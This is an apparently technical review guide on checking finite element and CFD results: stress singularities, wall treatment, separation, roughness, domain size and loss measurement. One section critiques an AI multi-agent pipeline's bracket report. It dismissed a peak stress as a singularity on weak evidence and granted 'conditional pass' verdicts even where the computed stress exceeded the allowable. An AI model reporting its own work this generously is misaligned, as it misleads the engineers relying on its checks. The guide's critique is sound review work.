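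*On the Detection of Stress Singularities in Finite Element Analysis* (Sinclair, Beisheim and Kardak, 2019) combined divergence checks with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' convergence checks and applied them to 265 finite element stresses at 32 singularities. The checks rejected all 265. Because every case was a known singularity, the test could not measure how often the checks raise false alarms. The closest evidence on that comes from *Effective Convergence Checks for Verifying Finite Element Stresses at Three-Dimensional Stress Concentrations* (Beisheim, Sinclair and Roache, 2019). At stress concentrations, where the true stress is finite, its convergence checks assigned the right level of error in 99 of 111 assessments and were one level too cautious in the other 12. The two studies share two authors, so an independent trial would be useful.

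A small fillet can make this test give the wrong result. More than about one radius away from a fillet, the stress is almost the same as around a sharp corner. If the radius is 1 mm and the three meshes have elements of 8, 4 and 2 mm, the steps will probably grow, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the peak is a singularity. The steps start to shrink only when the elements are smaller than the radius. A reviewer should therefore compare the finest element size with the radius on the drawing before accepting either conclusion.

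### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to trust a finite stress computed at a singular point. Where the exact maximum is infinite, every computed maximum has an infinite error. Suppose a model with a sharp corner gives a maximum stress of 300 MPa with 1 mm elements, about 219 MPa with 2 mm elements and 160 MPa with 4 mm elements. Against a limit of 250 MPa, it fails on the first mesh and passes on the other two. *Why worry about singularities*, by the analysis software maker ESRD, quotes the objection "We never see them" and attributes it to the habit of building a numerical model without considering the mathematical problem behind it.

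The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real stress concentration as a singularity. Both appear as a small red spot on a plot, and in both cases the computed stress rises when the analyst refines a coarse mesh. An analyst may also welcome a reason to disregard the peak. In COMSOL's *Singularities in Finite Element Models* (2015), a former consultant recalls the problem of reporting "ridiculously high stress peaks" to a customer. If the model includes a fillet at the corner, the stress there is finite, and it is wrong to call the peak a singularity.

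Leaving a small fillet out of the model can lead to both mistakes. A model that includes the fillet has a definite stress there, which a reviewer can check with a finer mesh or a handbook factor. NAFEMS points out that without the fillet, the predicted stress depends only on the element size. The model also omits the fillet radius, which controls the real peak. For a fillet that is small compared with the part, the peak stress varies as the radius to the power −0.455, so a 1 mm radius produces about twice the peak of a 5 mm one. On a coarse mesh, the stress computed at a sharp corner can be well below the real peak, although analysts sometimes defend the sharp corner as the cautious choice because its exact stress is infinite.

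### Zones that leave out the support

Analysts often exclude a singular spot from the results. COMSOL's *How to Identify and Resolve Singularities in the Model when Meshing* says that the stress converges at around two to three elements from the singularity. That is reasonable for a fixed point with several elements between it and the corner. If the analyst instead keeps the reading point two elements from the corner, the point moves closer to the corner as the mesh is refined, and the stress reading rises by the same 37% each time the element size is halved. An exclusion zone measured in elements also grows as the mesh gets coarser. A contributor to a PTC user forum warns in *Singularity on edge trying to remove* that big elements cover a lot of structure beyond the corner.

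The distance in millimetres from a singularity also affects whether a stress reading settles. Hawk Ridge Systems' *SolidWorks Simulation finding accurate stress results around singularities part 1* tracks the stress at several points near a singularity as the mesh becomes finer. Most readings settled, but one taken 0.1 inch (2.5 mm) from the outside was still drifting when the computer approached its limit.

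An excluded zone around a support may contain the place where the part would fail. In a cantilever, for example, the bending stress is highest at the clamp. Excluding the first tenth of the length lowers the highest reported bending stress by 10% if the load is at the tip, and by 19% if the load is spread evenly. The assessment also misses any fillet or bolt hole inside the zone. Analysts can guard against this by fixing the zone's size in millimetres before the run, as in a wing-spar case discussed later, and by assessing the excluded material with another method. A reviewer can start by asking for the highest stress both inside and outside the zone.

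### A bracket assessed from a photograph

*From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) describes a pipeline of nine AI agents, all running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, that produced a mesh, seven stress analyses and an engineering report in 22 minutes from one photograph of a steel L-bracket. The agents assumed a yield stress of 200 MPa and a shelf load of 200 N. They tried three kinds of support because the photograph could not show how firmly the screws would hold.

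| Support | Mesh | Peak stress | Largest deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three screw holes fixed | Fine | 1,651 MPa | 10.77 mm |
| Three screw holes fixed | Coarse | 1,166 MPa | 11.06 mm |
| Whole back face fixed | Fine | 799 MPa | 6.59 mm |
| Top hole fixed, lower two free to slide vertically | Fine | 2,024 MPa | 11.15 mm |

The report attributes the peak stress to a singularity at the edge of a fixed screw hole and excludes it from the strength check. The check instead uses a hand-calculated bending stress of 480 MPa, which is a moment of 12,500 N mm divided by a section modulus of 26.04 mm³. The pipeline recorded a "conditional pass" for mesh convergence because the deflection had changed by only 2.7% and the report treats the 29% gap in peak stress as acceptable at a singularity.

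The attribution is plausible because Williams's theory predicts infinite stress at a fixed edge, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The peak rose by 42% from the coarse mesh to the fine one, while the average element became about 1.8 times smaller. At a right-angled clamped steel edge, that refinement should raise the peak by only about 18%. The mesh may have been refined much more at the hole than elsewhere, which would explain the difference, but a real stress concentration that the coarse mesh failed to resolve could also produce a 42% rise. Two meshes give only one increase in peak stress, so a reader can't tell whether the increases grow or shrink as the mesh is refined.

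The bracket also has a real stress concentration at the first screw hole, where the vertical leg still carries its full bending moment. Plate theory gives a stress concentration factor of roughly 1.8 to 3 for a free hole in a bent plate, depending on the hole's diameter and the plate's thickness. Applied to 480 MPa, that suggests a real peak between 860 and 1,440 MPa. The estimate is rough because a screw changes the stress around its hole, but it is far above the hand-calculated figure.

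Before accepting that the fixed support causes the peak stress, a reviewer would want a plot showing the peak exactly on the fixed edge, and results from a third mesh with the element size at the hole stated. A run with a more realistic support, such as a screw pressing on the hole, would show how much of the peak remains. The report should also give the highest stress at the inside of the bend on each mesh. Wilke states that the average stress across the bend agrees with the hand calculation, but this doesn't establish the local peak.

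The outcome for this bracket would stay the same, since 480 MPa is already far above the allowable 133 MPa. Ignoring a local peak is also normal practice for ductile steel under a steady load, and Wilke leaves it to a professional engineer to judge whether the mesh is adequate. But the study still uses the dismissed peaks to rank its uncertainties. It counts the support as a factor of 2.5 in stress (799 to 2,024 MPa), and those figures would change with the mesh.

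The choice of stress matters more in the redesign, which doubles the thickness to 5 mm. The hand formula then gives 120 MPa, which is below the allowable value, but the finite element stress at the inner fillet is 156.6 MPa, 18% above it. Wilke's report uses the higher figure but again grants a conditional pass.

### Methods for stresses that do not converge

Sinclair says an analyst who recognises a singularity can either improve the model until the singularity disappears or find a meaningful way to interpret it. He does not count adding plasticity as truly removing the singularity, because metal responds elastically before it yields.

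Modelling the fillet is the most direct improvement, but the analyst still has to choose a radius. The smallest radius the drawing permits gives a higher stress than the nominal radius, so a reviewer should check which one the model uses.

At a weld toe the radius is irregular and often unknown. Hot-spot extrapolation avoids it by reading the surface stress a short distance away and extending a straight line to the toe. The usual rule for a plate of thickness t is

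hot-spot stress = 1.67 × (stress at 0.4t) − 0.67 × (stress at 1.0t)

The result leaves out the local effect of the toe, so the analyst must compare it with fatigue curves derived on the same basis. For coarse meshes, the analyst can instead read the stress at 0.5t and 1.5t, which would give a result 9% lower if the stress followed Williams's weld-toe formula exactly. Real differences are probably smaller, because other stresses dominate at these distances, but the submission should state the reading points.

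Stress linearisation, common in pressure-vessel design, replaces the stress through a wall with a straight line that carries the same force and moment. With y measured from the middle of a wall of thickness t, the two parts are

- membrane stress = (1/t) ∫ σ dy
- bending stress at the surface = (6/t²) ∫ σ y dy

Both integrals stay finite at a sharp corner because the stress grows more slowly than 1/r. The analyst chooses where to draw the line through the wall, and a line that misses the worst section gives a lower result. *NBC Number 06* (2016), a NAFEMS benchmark challenge, includes alternatives such as hand calculation and summing the nodal forces, which balance the applied load. A reviewer can use either to check the linearised values. All of these methods leave out the local peak, so none of them alone can show that a notch is safe from fatigue.

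Fracture mechanics replaces the infinite stress with K, the factor in Williams's formula. K converges as the mesh becomes finer, and the part is safe if K stays below a critical value measured in tests. *Stress Singularities, Stress Intensities And Fracture Initiation At Sharp Reentrant Corners* (Huang and Labossiere, 2002) uses this approach to predict when a sharp corner in a bent plate will start to crack. The units of K change with the notch angle, so a critical value measured at one angle does not apply directly to another. If the analyst assumes a crack instead, the result depends on its assumed length.

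The peak stress method estimates K from the singular peak itself. If the average element size d is known, the size-dependence cancels:

K ≈ 1.38 × peak stress × d^(1 − λ)

The constant holds for certain four-node elements in a prescribed pattern around the tip, and the notch must be at least three elements deep. Meneghetti and colleagues tested it in a comparison across ten Italian universities and seven commercial software packages. Five packages gave 1.38 to within 5%. The other two gave 1.84, because their post-processor used the stress at the centre of each element instead of extrapolating it to the corner. When the researchers set Ansys to use the centre stress, it also gave 1.84. Using the centre stress lowers the reported peak by 25%, so an analyst who combined it with the 1.38 constant would underestimate K by 25%.

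The method can also correct a misleading comparison of peaks. In fatigue tests of a cross-shaped welded joint, cracks started at the root, the unwelded gap inside the joint. However, a model with 1 mm elements under a nominal stress of 1 MPa gave a higher peak at the weld toe (2.39 MPa) than at the root (2.18 MPa). After allowing for the different exponents, Meneghetti and colleagues obtained 2.54 MPa at the toe and 3.07 MPa at the root. Their estimate of K at the toe was within 3% of the value from a mesh with elements as small as a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre.

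A reviewer can use the same constant to estimate how much an omitted radius matters. At the rounded end of a narrow slot, the real peak stress is about 2K/√(πρ), where ρ is the radius. If the analyst models the end as sharp and uses elements as long as the missing radius, the computed peak is about 36% too low. The computed peak matches the real one only when the elements are about 0.4 times as long as the radius, and on finer meshes it is too high.

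## How the flow next to a wall is modelled

The speed of a flow changes fastest next to a wall. The fluid touching the wall is at rest, while a fraction of a millimetre away it may already move at half its full speed. How steeply the speed rises determines the friction on the wall, which causes nearly all the pressure loss in a long straight duct and much of the drag on a streamlined body.

### Three layers within a millimetre

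Let τ be the friction force per unit area of wall, ρ the density of the fluid and ν its viscosity divided by its density. The friction velocity is u_τ = √(τ/ρ). For a point at distance y from the wall, where the fluid moves at speed u, engineers define

y+ = y u_τ/ν and u+ = u/u_τ

In these units, the average speed near almost any smooth wall follows the same curve, as long as the flow is turbulent and stays attached to the wall. *Boundary treatment algorithms for meshfree RANS turbulence modeling* (2026) puts the boundaries between its three layers at y+ values of 5 and 30:

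- In the viscous sublayer, below 5, viscosity damps the turbulence and u+ = y+.
- In the buffer layer, from 5 to 30, viscosity and turbulence both matter and neither simple formula fits.
- In the logarithmic layer, above 30, turbulence dominates and u+ = (1/0.41) ln y+ + 5.0.

The last formula is the log law. It holds well up to roughly a fifth of the thickness of the boundary layer, the region where the wall slows the flow.

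Take water flowing at 1 m/s through a smooth pipe 0.1 m in diameter, with ν = 10⁻⁶ m²/s. The Reynolds number, speed times diameter divided by ν, is 100,000, and the standard formula for smooth pipes gives a friction factor f of about 0.018. It follows that

- pressure drop per metre = (f/D)(ρU²/2) = 0.18 × 500 = 90 Pa
- wall friction = fρU²/8 = 2.25 Pa
- friction velocity = √(2.25/1000) = 0.047 m/s
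- distance at which y+ is 1 = ν/u_τ = 0.02 mm

The sublayer is therefore about 0.1 mm thick, and the buffer layer ends 0.63 mm from the wall. At that distance, little more than 1% of the pipe's radius, the water already moves at 0.63 m/s.

### Two treatments and the meshes that fit them

The analyst can resolve the layer by placing the first computed point near y+ = 1 and calculating the friction from the slope of the velocity there, or place that point in the logarithmic layer and use a wall function, which calculates the friction from the log law. If each cell in the pipe is 20% thicker than the one before it, the first method needs about 30 cells between the wall and the centre, while a wall function with the first point at y+ = 50 needs about 10.

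The usual target of y+ = 1 does not suit every turbulence model. Eça, Pereira and Vaz (2018), in *Viscous flow simulations at high Reynolds numbers without wall functions*, tested it on a flat plate, an airfoil and a tanker hull. At y+ = 1, the numerical uncertainty in friction was below 1% with the Spalart-Allmaras model, which solves one extra equation for turbulence, but above 5% in every case with SST, another very common model, which solves two. SST needed a y+ of about 0.1 to match Spalart-Allmaras.

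Much larger errors occur when the mesh and the treatment do not match. Suppose the analyst has no wall function and the first point lies at y+ = 50, about 1 mm from the pipe wall. The program draws a straight line from zero speed at the wall to the speed at that point and multiplies its slope by the viscosity. *Assimilating rough features* (2026) warns that this slope cannot give the wall friction when the first point is in the logarithmic layer. The share of the true friction that it recovers is u+/y+:

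| y+ of the first point | Distance from the pipe wall | u+ | Friction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 mm | 1.0 | 100% |
| 30 | 0.63 mm | 13.3 | 44% |
| 50 | 1.05 mm | 14.5 | 29% |
| 100 | 2.1 mm | 16.2 | 16% |

At y+ = 50 the calculated pressure drop is 26 Pa per metre instead of 90.

This calculation assumes that the speed at the first point is correct and that only the fluid's own viscosity acts between that point and the wall. In a simulation with a fixed flow rate, the weaker friction would let the water near the wall speed up. Even if that water reached the pipe's average speed of 1 m/s, the program would calculate only about 42% of the correct friction. If the analyst fixes the pressure drop instead, the friction must balance it and is therefore correct, but the calculated flow rate is too high. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the input file fixes the flow rate or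 the pressure drop.

A wall function on a mesh that is too fine also gives too little friction. If the first point is at y+ = 2 and has the correct speed, solving the log law gives only 19% of the true friction. *On some numerical methods in application to low-Reynolds-number turbulence models* compares a standard and a more elaborate wall function on several meshes and finds that both fail on a fine one. Many programs avoid the worst of this error by switching to u+ = y+ below about y+ = 11, where the two formulas meet. The friction is still nearly a fifth too low if the first point is at about y+ = 11, in the buffer layer, because the real u+ there is about 9 and both formulas give about 11.

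These limits complicate a mesh convergence study. If the first mesh has y+ = 60, halving all the cells twice moves the first point to 30 and then to 15, which is in the buffer layer. The third result may differ from the second because the wall function no longer applies, so the three runs do not measure discretization error alone. The effect can be sizeable even with well-refined meshes. In *On The Application Of Wall Functions In Ship Viscous Flows*, Eça and Hoekstra (2011) found that varying the distance at which the wall function takes over changed the friction and pressure resistance by more than 10% in some cases. One way to avoid the problem is to refine every cell except the one next to the wall and test that cell's height separately.

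A mesh that suits one flow rate may not suit another. If an analyst reuses the pipe's full-flow mesh at 0.1 m/s, the first point drops from y+ = 50 to about 6.5, which moves it from the logarithmic layer almost into the sublayer. A y+ map of each case would show this.

### Automatic wall treatments

Many programs now offer an automatic treatment that blends the sublayer and log formulas, so the first point can in principle lie at any y+. This makes mismatches much less harmful, but the result still depends on the mesh. Ansys' *y+-Insensitive Near-Wall Treatment for ω-based Turbulence Models* describes two versions that agree when y+ is below 1 and the cells grow slowly, but differ on coarser meshes. The manual still recommends a fine mesh.

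Knopp (2006), in *On Grid-Independence of RANS Predictions for Aerodynamic Flows Using Model-Consistent Universal Wall-Functions*, traces part of the problem to the blended formula itself. The formula and the turbulence model used in the rest of the flow imply slightly different velocity profiles in the buffer layer. Friction can be 10 to 15% off as a result. Knopp derived new formulas from the turbulence models themselves, and on a flat plate the friction then hardly depended on the mesh. On a transonic airfoil, where a shock makes the flow separate, the drag still did:

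| y+ of the first point | Drag coefficient | Difference from the measured 0.0242 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0257 | +6% |
| 10 | 0.0248 | +2% |
| 20 | 0.0230 | −5% |
| 40 | 0.0217 | −10% |
| 60 | 0.0215 | −11% |

The coarsest mesh gave 16% less drag than the finest. Lift varied by only about 1%, so a reviewer who checked only the lift would miss the error. The computed drag matched the measured drag at a y+ between 10 and 20, but only because errors cancelled there, as in Hosder's duct. When Knopp changed the turbulence model, the drag changed by 3 to 5%, so above y+ = 10 the near-wall mesh affected the drag on this airfoil more than the choice of model did.

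A reviewer cannot tell from the name of the wall treatment in an input file whether the mesh resolves the layer. The example in *Backward facing step*, part of the manual for the widely used free flow solver OpenFOAM, specifies a wall function that works at any y+, so the same line could appear in the file for a mesh with y+ = 0.5 or 50.

### Why separation comes too late

When a duct widens, the flow slows and its pressure rises. The slow fluid next to the wall has little momentum to carry it towards the higher pressure, and if the pressure rises too steeply, this fluid stops and flows backwards. The main stream then leaves the wall, which engineers call separation. Separation also happens on the inner wall of a bend, where the pressure rises again towards the exit, and on the upper side of a wing at a steep angle, where it causes stall.

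Separation increases the pressure loss because the main stream no longer fills the duct. Suppose the 0.1 m pipe leads into a diffuser, a widening section whose exit has twice the pipe's area. If the flow fills the exit, it slows from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s. If a separated region takes up half of the exit, the main stream leaves at 1 m/s and slows only by mixing further downstream. The momentum balance for that mixing gives a total-pressure loss of ½ρ(1 − 0.5)², or 125 Pa, as much as in 1.4 m of straight pipe. A simulation in which the flow stays attached leaves out this loss. The amount of this loss that the analyst reports also depends on the location of the downstream measuring section.

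Standard wall functions tend to delay separation because they describe a layer that is not slowing down. Ansys' *Wall Treatment for ε-based Models* states the assumption: in the cell next to the wall, turbulence is produced as fast as it dies away. The simple log law also takes the shear stress to be the same at the first point as at the wall. In a rising pressure it is higher. Ignoring changes in the slow fluid's own momentum,

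stress at distance y = wall friction + y × (pressure rise per metre)

If the diffuser is half a metre long, the ideal pressure rise averages 750 Pa per metre, which makes the shear stress at the first mesh point, 1.05 mm from the wall, 0.8 Pa higher than at the wall. The difference is modest where the wall friction is still 2.25 Pa, but once the friction has fallen to 0.5 Pa, the stress at the first point is 2.6 times the stress at the wall, and a wall function that equates the two overstates the friction. The log law also gives forward friction as long as the fluid at the first point moves forward, so the results cannot show a thin layer of reversed flow between that point and the wall.

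Knopp adds that the mesh requirement breaks down near separation. The friction velocity falls to zero there, and so does y+, even if the cell height stays the same. So even if the first mesh points lie correctly in the logarithmic layer upstream, some of those closer to the separation point lie in the buffer layer.

Turbulence models can predict separation too late, even on a fine mesh. Most models in industrial use calculate the time-averaged flow and represent the eddies as extra viscosity. The best known is the k-ε model, which solves one equation for the energy of the turbulence and another for the rate at which it dissipates. In a slowing flow it tends to predict too much mixing, which carries fast fluid towards the wall and keeps the fluid there moving. In a real bend, the curvature of the inner wall damps turbulence, but the simplest models leave this effect out.

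On wings, the error delays the predicted stall. *On the performance of RANS turbulence models in predicting static stall* compares four models on two airfoils. All four matched measured lift and drag well while the flow was attached, but on one airfoil three predicted stall 2 degrees too late. Between the real and predicted stall angles, such a simulation shows high lift and moderate drag when the real wing has already stalled. Agreement with tests at small angles is therefore poor evidence that a result near stall is correct.

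### Three tests against measurements

The clearest case of missed separation is the flow through a flat diffuser with one sloping wall. Iaccarino (2001), in *Predictions of a Turbulent Separated Flow Using Commercial CFD Codes*, simulated it in three commercial programs with y+ below 1 along every wall. In the experiment, the flow separated about 7 inlet heights downstream and reattached at about 30. The k-ε model predicted no separation in any of the programs. The v²-f model, which also tracks turbulent motion at right angles to the wall, predicted the length of the separated region to within 6%.

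Doubling the number of mesh points in each direction hardly changed the k-ε result. A reviewer would have seen a resolved wall layer and a successful mesh convergence study, even though the predicted flow was qualitatively wrong. Iaccarino also cites an earlier calculation of a similar diffuser, which combined a more advanced turbulence model with a wall function and agreed well with measurements. In this flow, the choice of turbulence model mattered more than a fine mesh at the wall.

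The second test is a backward-facing step, where a channel suddenly widens and the flow reattaches some distance downstream. *A Critical Comparison of Several Low Reynolds Number k-e Turbulence Models* (Steffen, 1993) compares the standard k-ε model, used with a wall function, to versions of the model that resolve the near-wall layer. The other step results in the table come from the *2D Backward Facing Step Validation Case*, including its pages on the SST and k-e-Rt models, on the Turbulence Modeling Resource, a reference website that began at NASA. According to the site, its validation cases did not have thorough mesh studies.

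| Turbulence model | Reattachment, in step heights |
|---|---|
| Measured | 6.26 ± 0.10 |
| k-ε with wall function, y+ about 30 | 5.5 |
| k-ε, resolved (Launder-Sharma version) | 5.4 |
| k-ε, resolved (Shih-Lumley version) | 5.1 |
| k-ε, resolved (Jones-Launder version) | 4.9 |
| Spalart-Allmaras | 6.1 |
| k-e-Rt | 6.3 |
| SST | 6.5 |

The wall function did slightly better than the three resolved versions, and Steffen found that it also predicted friction along the wall best. This does not show that wall functions are safe for separated flow in general, because the flow at a step separates at the sharp edge whatever the wall treatment, whereas in a diffuser the simulation has to predict whether and where it separates.

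The step is also a weak test of how well a model predicts loss. The channel widens only from eight step heights to nine, so the momentum balance used for the diffuser gives a mixing loss of (1 − 8/9)², or about 1.2% of the incoming kinetic energy, wherever the flow reattaches. Good agreement on a step therefore doesn't validate a model's prediction of the onset of separation or the loss in a diffuser.

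On the third test, a smooth hump on a wind tunnel wall, the error has the opposite sign. The measured flow separates at 0.665 hump lengths and reattaches at 1.1. The Turbulence Modeling Resource gives 0.661 and about 1.27 for the Spalart-Allmaras model, and 0.654 and about 1.26 for SST, so both make the separated region about 40% too long. According to its *2D NASA Wall-Mounted Hump Separated Flow Validation Case*, models tend to predict too little turbulent stress in the separated flow, which delays reattachment. In a duct, a separated region that is too long would usually overstate the loss.

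Both models predict the separation point well, but according to the *UFR 3-34 Description* from ERCOFTAC, a European network for flow research, this is not very difficult because the shape of the hump changes abruptly. The diffuser is the harder test of delayed separation and the closest of the three to real ducts, although a flat diffuser lacks their corners. Bonnici, Prince and Garry found in *Turbulence Model Assessment of the Separated Flow in the Stanford Diffuser* that models with a simple eddy viscosity also fail in highly asymmetric diffusers.

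A reviewer can start with the wall friction, where negative values mark reversed flow. Handbook charts show the combinations of diffuser angle and length at which flow normally separates. If the charts predict separation and the simulation shows none, the next step is to rerun the case with a different type of turbulence model.

### Roughness settings

Programs commonly treat a wall as smooth unless the analyst enters a roughness. The standard Colebrook formula shows what this setting is worth in the 0.1 m pipe:

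| Pipe wall | Roughness | Friction factor | Pressure drop per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0 | 0.018 | 90 Pa |
| New commercial steel | 0.045 mm | 0.020 | 100 Pa |
| Cast iron | 0.26 mm | 0.027 | 133 Pa |

If the pipe is cast iron and the analyst leaves the roughness at zero, the calculated loss is about a third too low. The relative error grows with speed, because the friction factor of a smooth wall keeps falling as the Reynolds number rises, while that of a rough wall levels off.

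As *Assimilating rough features* explains, programs of this type usually include roughness by changing the wall function. For a very rough wall, the log law becomes

u+ = (1/0.41) ln(y/k) + 8.5

where k is the equivalent sand-grain roughness, the size of the sand grains that would cause the same friction. It is not the average roughness Ra on a machining drawing, and for many surfaces it is several times larger. An analyst who types Ra into the field for k therefore understates the friction, even though the input file shows a rough wall and a value that matches the drawing.

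The formula also conflicts with a mesh fine enough to resolve the flow next to the wall. In the cast-iron pipe, a first point 0.02 mm from the wall would lie far below the tops of the bumps, where the formula has no meaning. Programs handle this case differently, and some limit the roughness or shift the wall internally. If a submission combines a low y+ with a large roughness, the reviewer should compare the computed friction in a straight section with the Colebrook value. This check takes a few minutes by hand.

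### Where a coarse mesh overstates the loss

A coarse mesh near the wall can also make a design look worse than it is, because the wall functions used with it assume turbulent flow. The first part of a boundary layer is often laminar, meaning smooth and free of eddies, and has much lower friction. On a smooth plate 1 m long in a calm stream of water at 0.3 m/s, the flow would probably stay laminar to the end. Textbook formulas give about two and a half times as much friction for turbulent flow at that speed. A wall function would overstate the drag by roughly that factor, and so would a fine mesh if the turbulence model treated the whole layer as turbulent. Small fans, low-speed airfoils and the first blades of a turbine are most likely to have long laminar stretches.

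Another cause is false mixing, in which a coarse mesh blurs steep changes in speed much as extra viscosity would, especially with a low-order numerical scheme. If two equal streams at 0.9 and 1.1 m/s blend into one at 1.0 m/s, momentum stays the same but 1% of the kinetic energy is lost. When this happens in cell after cell along a duct, the calculated total-pressure loss can be too high even though the wall friction is too low. A reviewer can look for a gradual drop in total pressure in the middle of the stream, outside the boundary layers, where an ideal flow would lose almost none.

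The two errors can also offset each other. The reviewer can check for this in a straight duct with fully developed flow, where the pressure drop times the cross-sectional area must equal the friction force on the walls. If the duct is also smooth, the friction factor gives an independent value for both the pressure drop and the wall friction.

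## Domain size and solver stopping rules

The air around a wing or a building has no outer edge, so the analyst encloses the body in a box, the computational domain, and prescribes the flow at its faces. Commonly, air enters the front face at a fixed speed, leaves through the back at a fixed pressure, and can slide along the sides but not cross them. If the faces are too close to the body, they constrain the flow around it, as the walls of a small wind tunnel would.

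### Blockage around a building

A body in the simulated domain leaves less room for the air, which speeds up to get past. If the body fills 3% of the cross-section, a blockage ratio of 3%, the air beside it moves about 3% faster on average. Forces grow with the square of the speed, so they rise by roughly 6%. This estimate is crude because the wake takes up room as well. The usual upper limit on the blockage ratio for buildings is 3%. Limits in other fields are looser. For example, *Numerical investigation of the vortex-induced vibration of an elastically mounted circular cylinder* assumes that 5% is adequate.

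*AIJ guidelines for practical applications of CFD to pedestrian wind environment* (Tominaga, Mochida and colleagues, 2008) gives the recommendations of the Architectural Institute of Japan. *Optimising the computational domain size in CFD simulations of tall buildings* (Abu-Zidan, Mendis and Gunawardena, 2021) tests the equivalent European recommendations on a tower 200 m high and 40 m wide, then proposes a smaller domain. The distances below are multiples of the building height H.

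| Recommendation | Upstream | Each side | Downstream | Blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines | 5H | 5H | 15H | At most 3% |
| Tominaga and colleagues | Matched to the wind tunnel | 5H | 10H | At most 3% |
| Abu-Zidan and colleagues, single tall building | 3H | 3H | 3H | 0.8% |

Abu-Zidan and colleagues changed one distance at a time and compared the surface pressures with those in a much larger domain. The upstream distance mattered most. A short one raised the pressure on the front of the tower and lowered it on the other faces, so the calculated wind load was too high. Placing the sides 1.5H away caused errors of up to 4.5%, and placing the outlet 3H downstream caused errors of less than 2%. With the European distances, no error exceeded 0.4%. All the simulations were steady, so they give less support for using the short downstream distance when a tower's wake swings from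 side to side.

### Lift and the distant boundary

A wing simulation needs a domain much larger than the wing itself. The wing produces lift by deflecting the air, and in a two-dimensional simulation this disturbance fades only in inverse proportion to distance. (Around a real wing of finite span, it fades with the inverse square of distance.) A boundary that forces the air to flow straight therefore disturbs the flow at the wing even from many chords away (a chord is the wing's length from front to back).

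Golmirzaee and Wood (2024), in *Some effects of domain size and boundary conditions*, simulated the NACA 0012, a standard symmetrical airfoil, in square domains of different sizes. The table gives their results at an angle of 10 degrees. The errors are relative to values they extrapolated to an infinite domain.

| Distance to boundary, in chords | Drag coefficient | Error in drag | Error in lift |
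|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01990 | +64% | −2.6% |
| 10 | 0.01449 | +19% | −1.1% |
| 30 | 0.01294 | +6% | −0.4% |
| 100 | 0.01239 | +2% | −0.1% |
| 500 | 0.01219 | +0.2% | Below 0.1% |

Many published studies place the outer boundary 30 chords or less from the airfoil. The Turbulence Modeling Resource's *2D NACA 0012 Airfoil Validation Case* (2014) shows that, at a 15-degree angle of attack, a boundary at 30 chords noticeably affects the results, especially drag, while one at 500 chords has little effect.

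Nearly all of the extra drag came from pressure and very little from friction. Golmirzaee and Wood fitted it with

extra drag coefficient ≈ 0.0205 × (lift coefficient)² / (distance in chords)

Doubling the lift quadruples the error from limited domain size, so a domain test without lift is weak. *Effect of leading edge geometry on aerodynamic performance of a flat plate* (2026) compares three domains at zero incidence and finds that the drag changes by at most about 0.15%. A domain chosen this way may still be too small when the plate is tilted and generates lift.

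The conditions set at the boundary matter as much as its distance. With the boundary 30 chords away, a setting that Golmirzaee and Wood took from an OpenFOAM tutorial gave a drag 31% too high. When they instead included the slight deflection of the air that the wing's lift would cause at the boundary, the drag was within 0.3% of the correct value with the boundary only 5 chords away.

At very steep angles, blockage becomes the main source of error. Golmirzaee and Wood (2024), in *Far-field Boundary Conditions for Airfoil Simulation at High Incidence*, tilted the same airfoil to 45 degrees. With the boundary at 10 chords, the drag, lift and turning moment were all about 5% too high. The tilted airfoil blocks 3.5% of that domain, for which the crude estimate above gives 7%. A wind-tunnel correction removed only about half of the error.

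In these cases a small domain overstates the drag or the wind load, which is the safe direction for most designs. But it makes a comparison misleading if the domains differ in size. If an analyst runs the old wing in a domain of 30 chords and the new one in a domain of 500, the drag falls by 6% even if the wings are identical. The error can also change sign with the boundary condition. Side faces held at a fixed pressure let the air spread outwards, as in an open-jet wind tunnel, where the measured drag tends to be too low.

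Occasionally the position of the outer boundary changes the kind of flow. *Direct numerical simulation of cambered airfoil aerodynamics at Re = 20,000* (2021) varies the domain radius from 3.5 to 50 chords. At an angle of attack of 8 degrees, a small separated region moved between the front and the rear of the airfoil as the domain size changed, but the lift changed little.

### Where the analyst reads the loss in a duct

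In a duct, the analyst chooses where the model ends and at which plane to read the pressure. Suppose water flows at speed U, with dynamic pressure q = ½ρU², into a pipe that suddenly widens to twice its area, an area ratio of 0.5. The water enters the wide pipe as a jet that fills half of the cross-section, like the main stream in the separated diffuser, so the mixing loss, known as the Borda-Carnot loss, is also (1 − 0.5)²q, or 0.25q.

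Hardly any of it has occurred at the step itself. Suppose that at some plane further on the jet fills a share s of the section and the rest of the water is at rest on average. The jet then moves at 0.5U/s. If wall friction is negligible, the momentum balance between the step and that plane gives

- rise in static pressure = (1 − 0.5/s) q
- loss of total pressure in the jet = (0.5/s − 0.25/s²) q

As a shortcut, many analysts add the dynamic pressure of the average speed, 0.25q, to the static pressure. This treats the flow as fully mixed at every plane and gives a loss of (0.5/s − 0.25)q.

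| Share of the section that the jet fills | Loss from total pressure, averaged over the flow | Loss from static pressure and average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (at the step) | 0 | 0.75q |
| 60% | 0.14q | 0.58q |
| 75% | 0.22q | 0.42q |
| 90% | 0.25q | 0.31q |
| 100% (fully mixed) | 0.25q | 0.25q |

At the plane where the jet fills 60% of the section, one averaging method understates the loss by 44% and the other gives more than twice the actual loss. Reporting the plane's position is therefore of little use unless the submitter also reports the averaging method.

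An outlet that cuts through the mixing region hides part of the loss. It also usually imposes a uniform pressure where the real pressure varies, and it can draw water back into the model from outside. Many programs log a warning when flow reverses at the outlet.

A plane too far downstream adds wall friction to the measured loss. If the inlet is the 0.1 m pipe used earlier, with water at 1 m/s, the mixing loss is again 125 Pa, and each metre of the wider pipe adds about 17 Pa of friction loss. Total pressure plotted along the pipe falls quickly in the mixing region and then in a straight line. Extending that line back to the step separates the mixing loss from the friction loss.

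### Residuals and the size of the error

Even with the boundaries in the right place, the reported value depends on when the solver stops. Most programs print the residual divided by a reference, such as its initial value or the typical size of the terms in the equation, and stop when this ratio falls below a set level.

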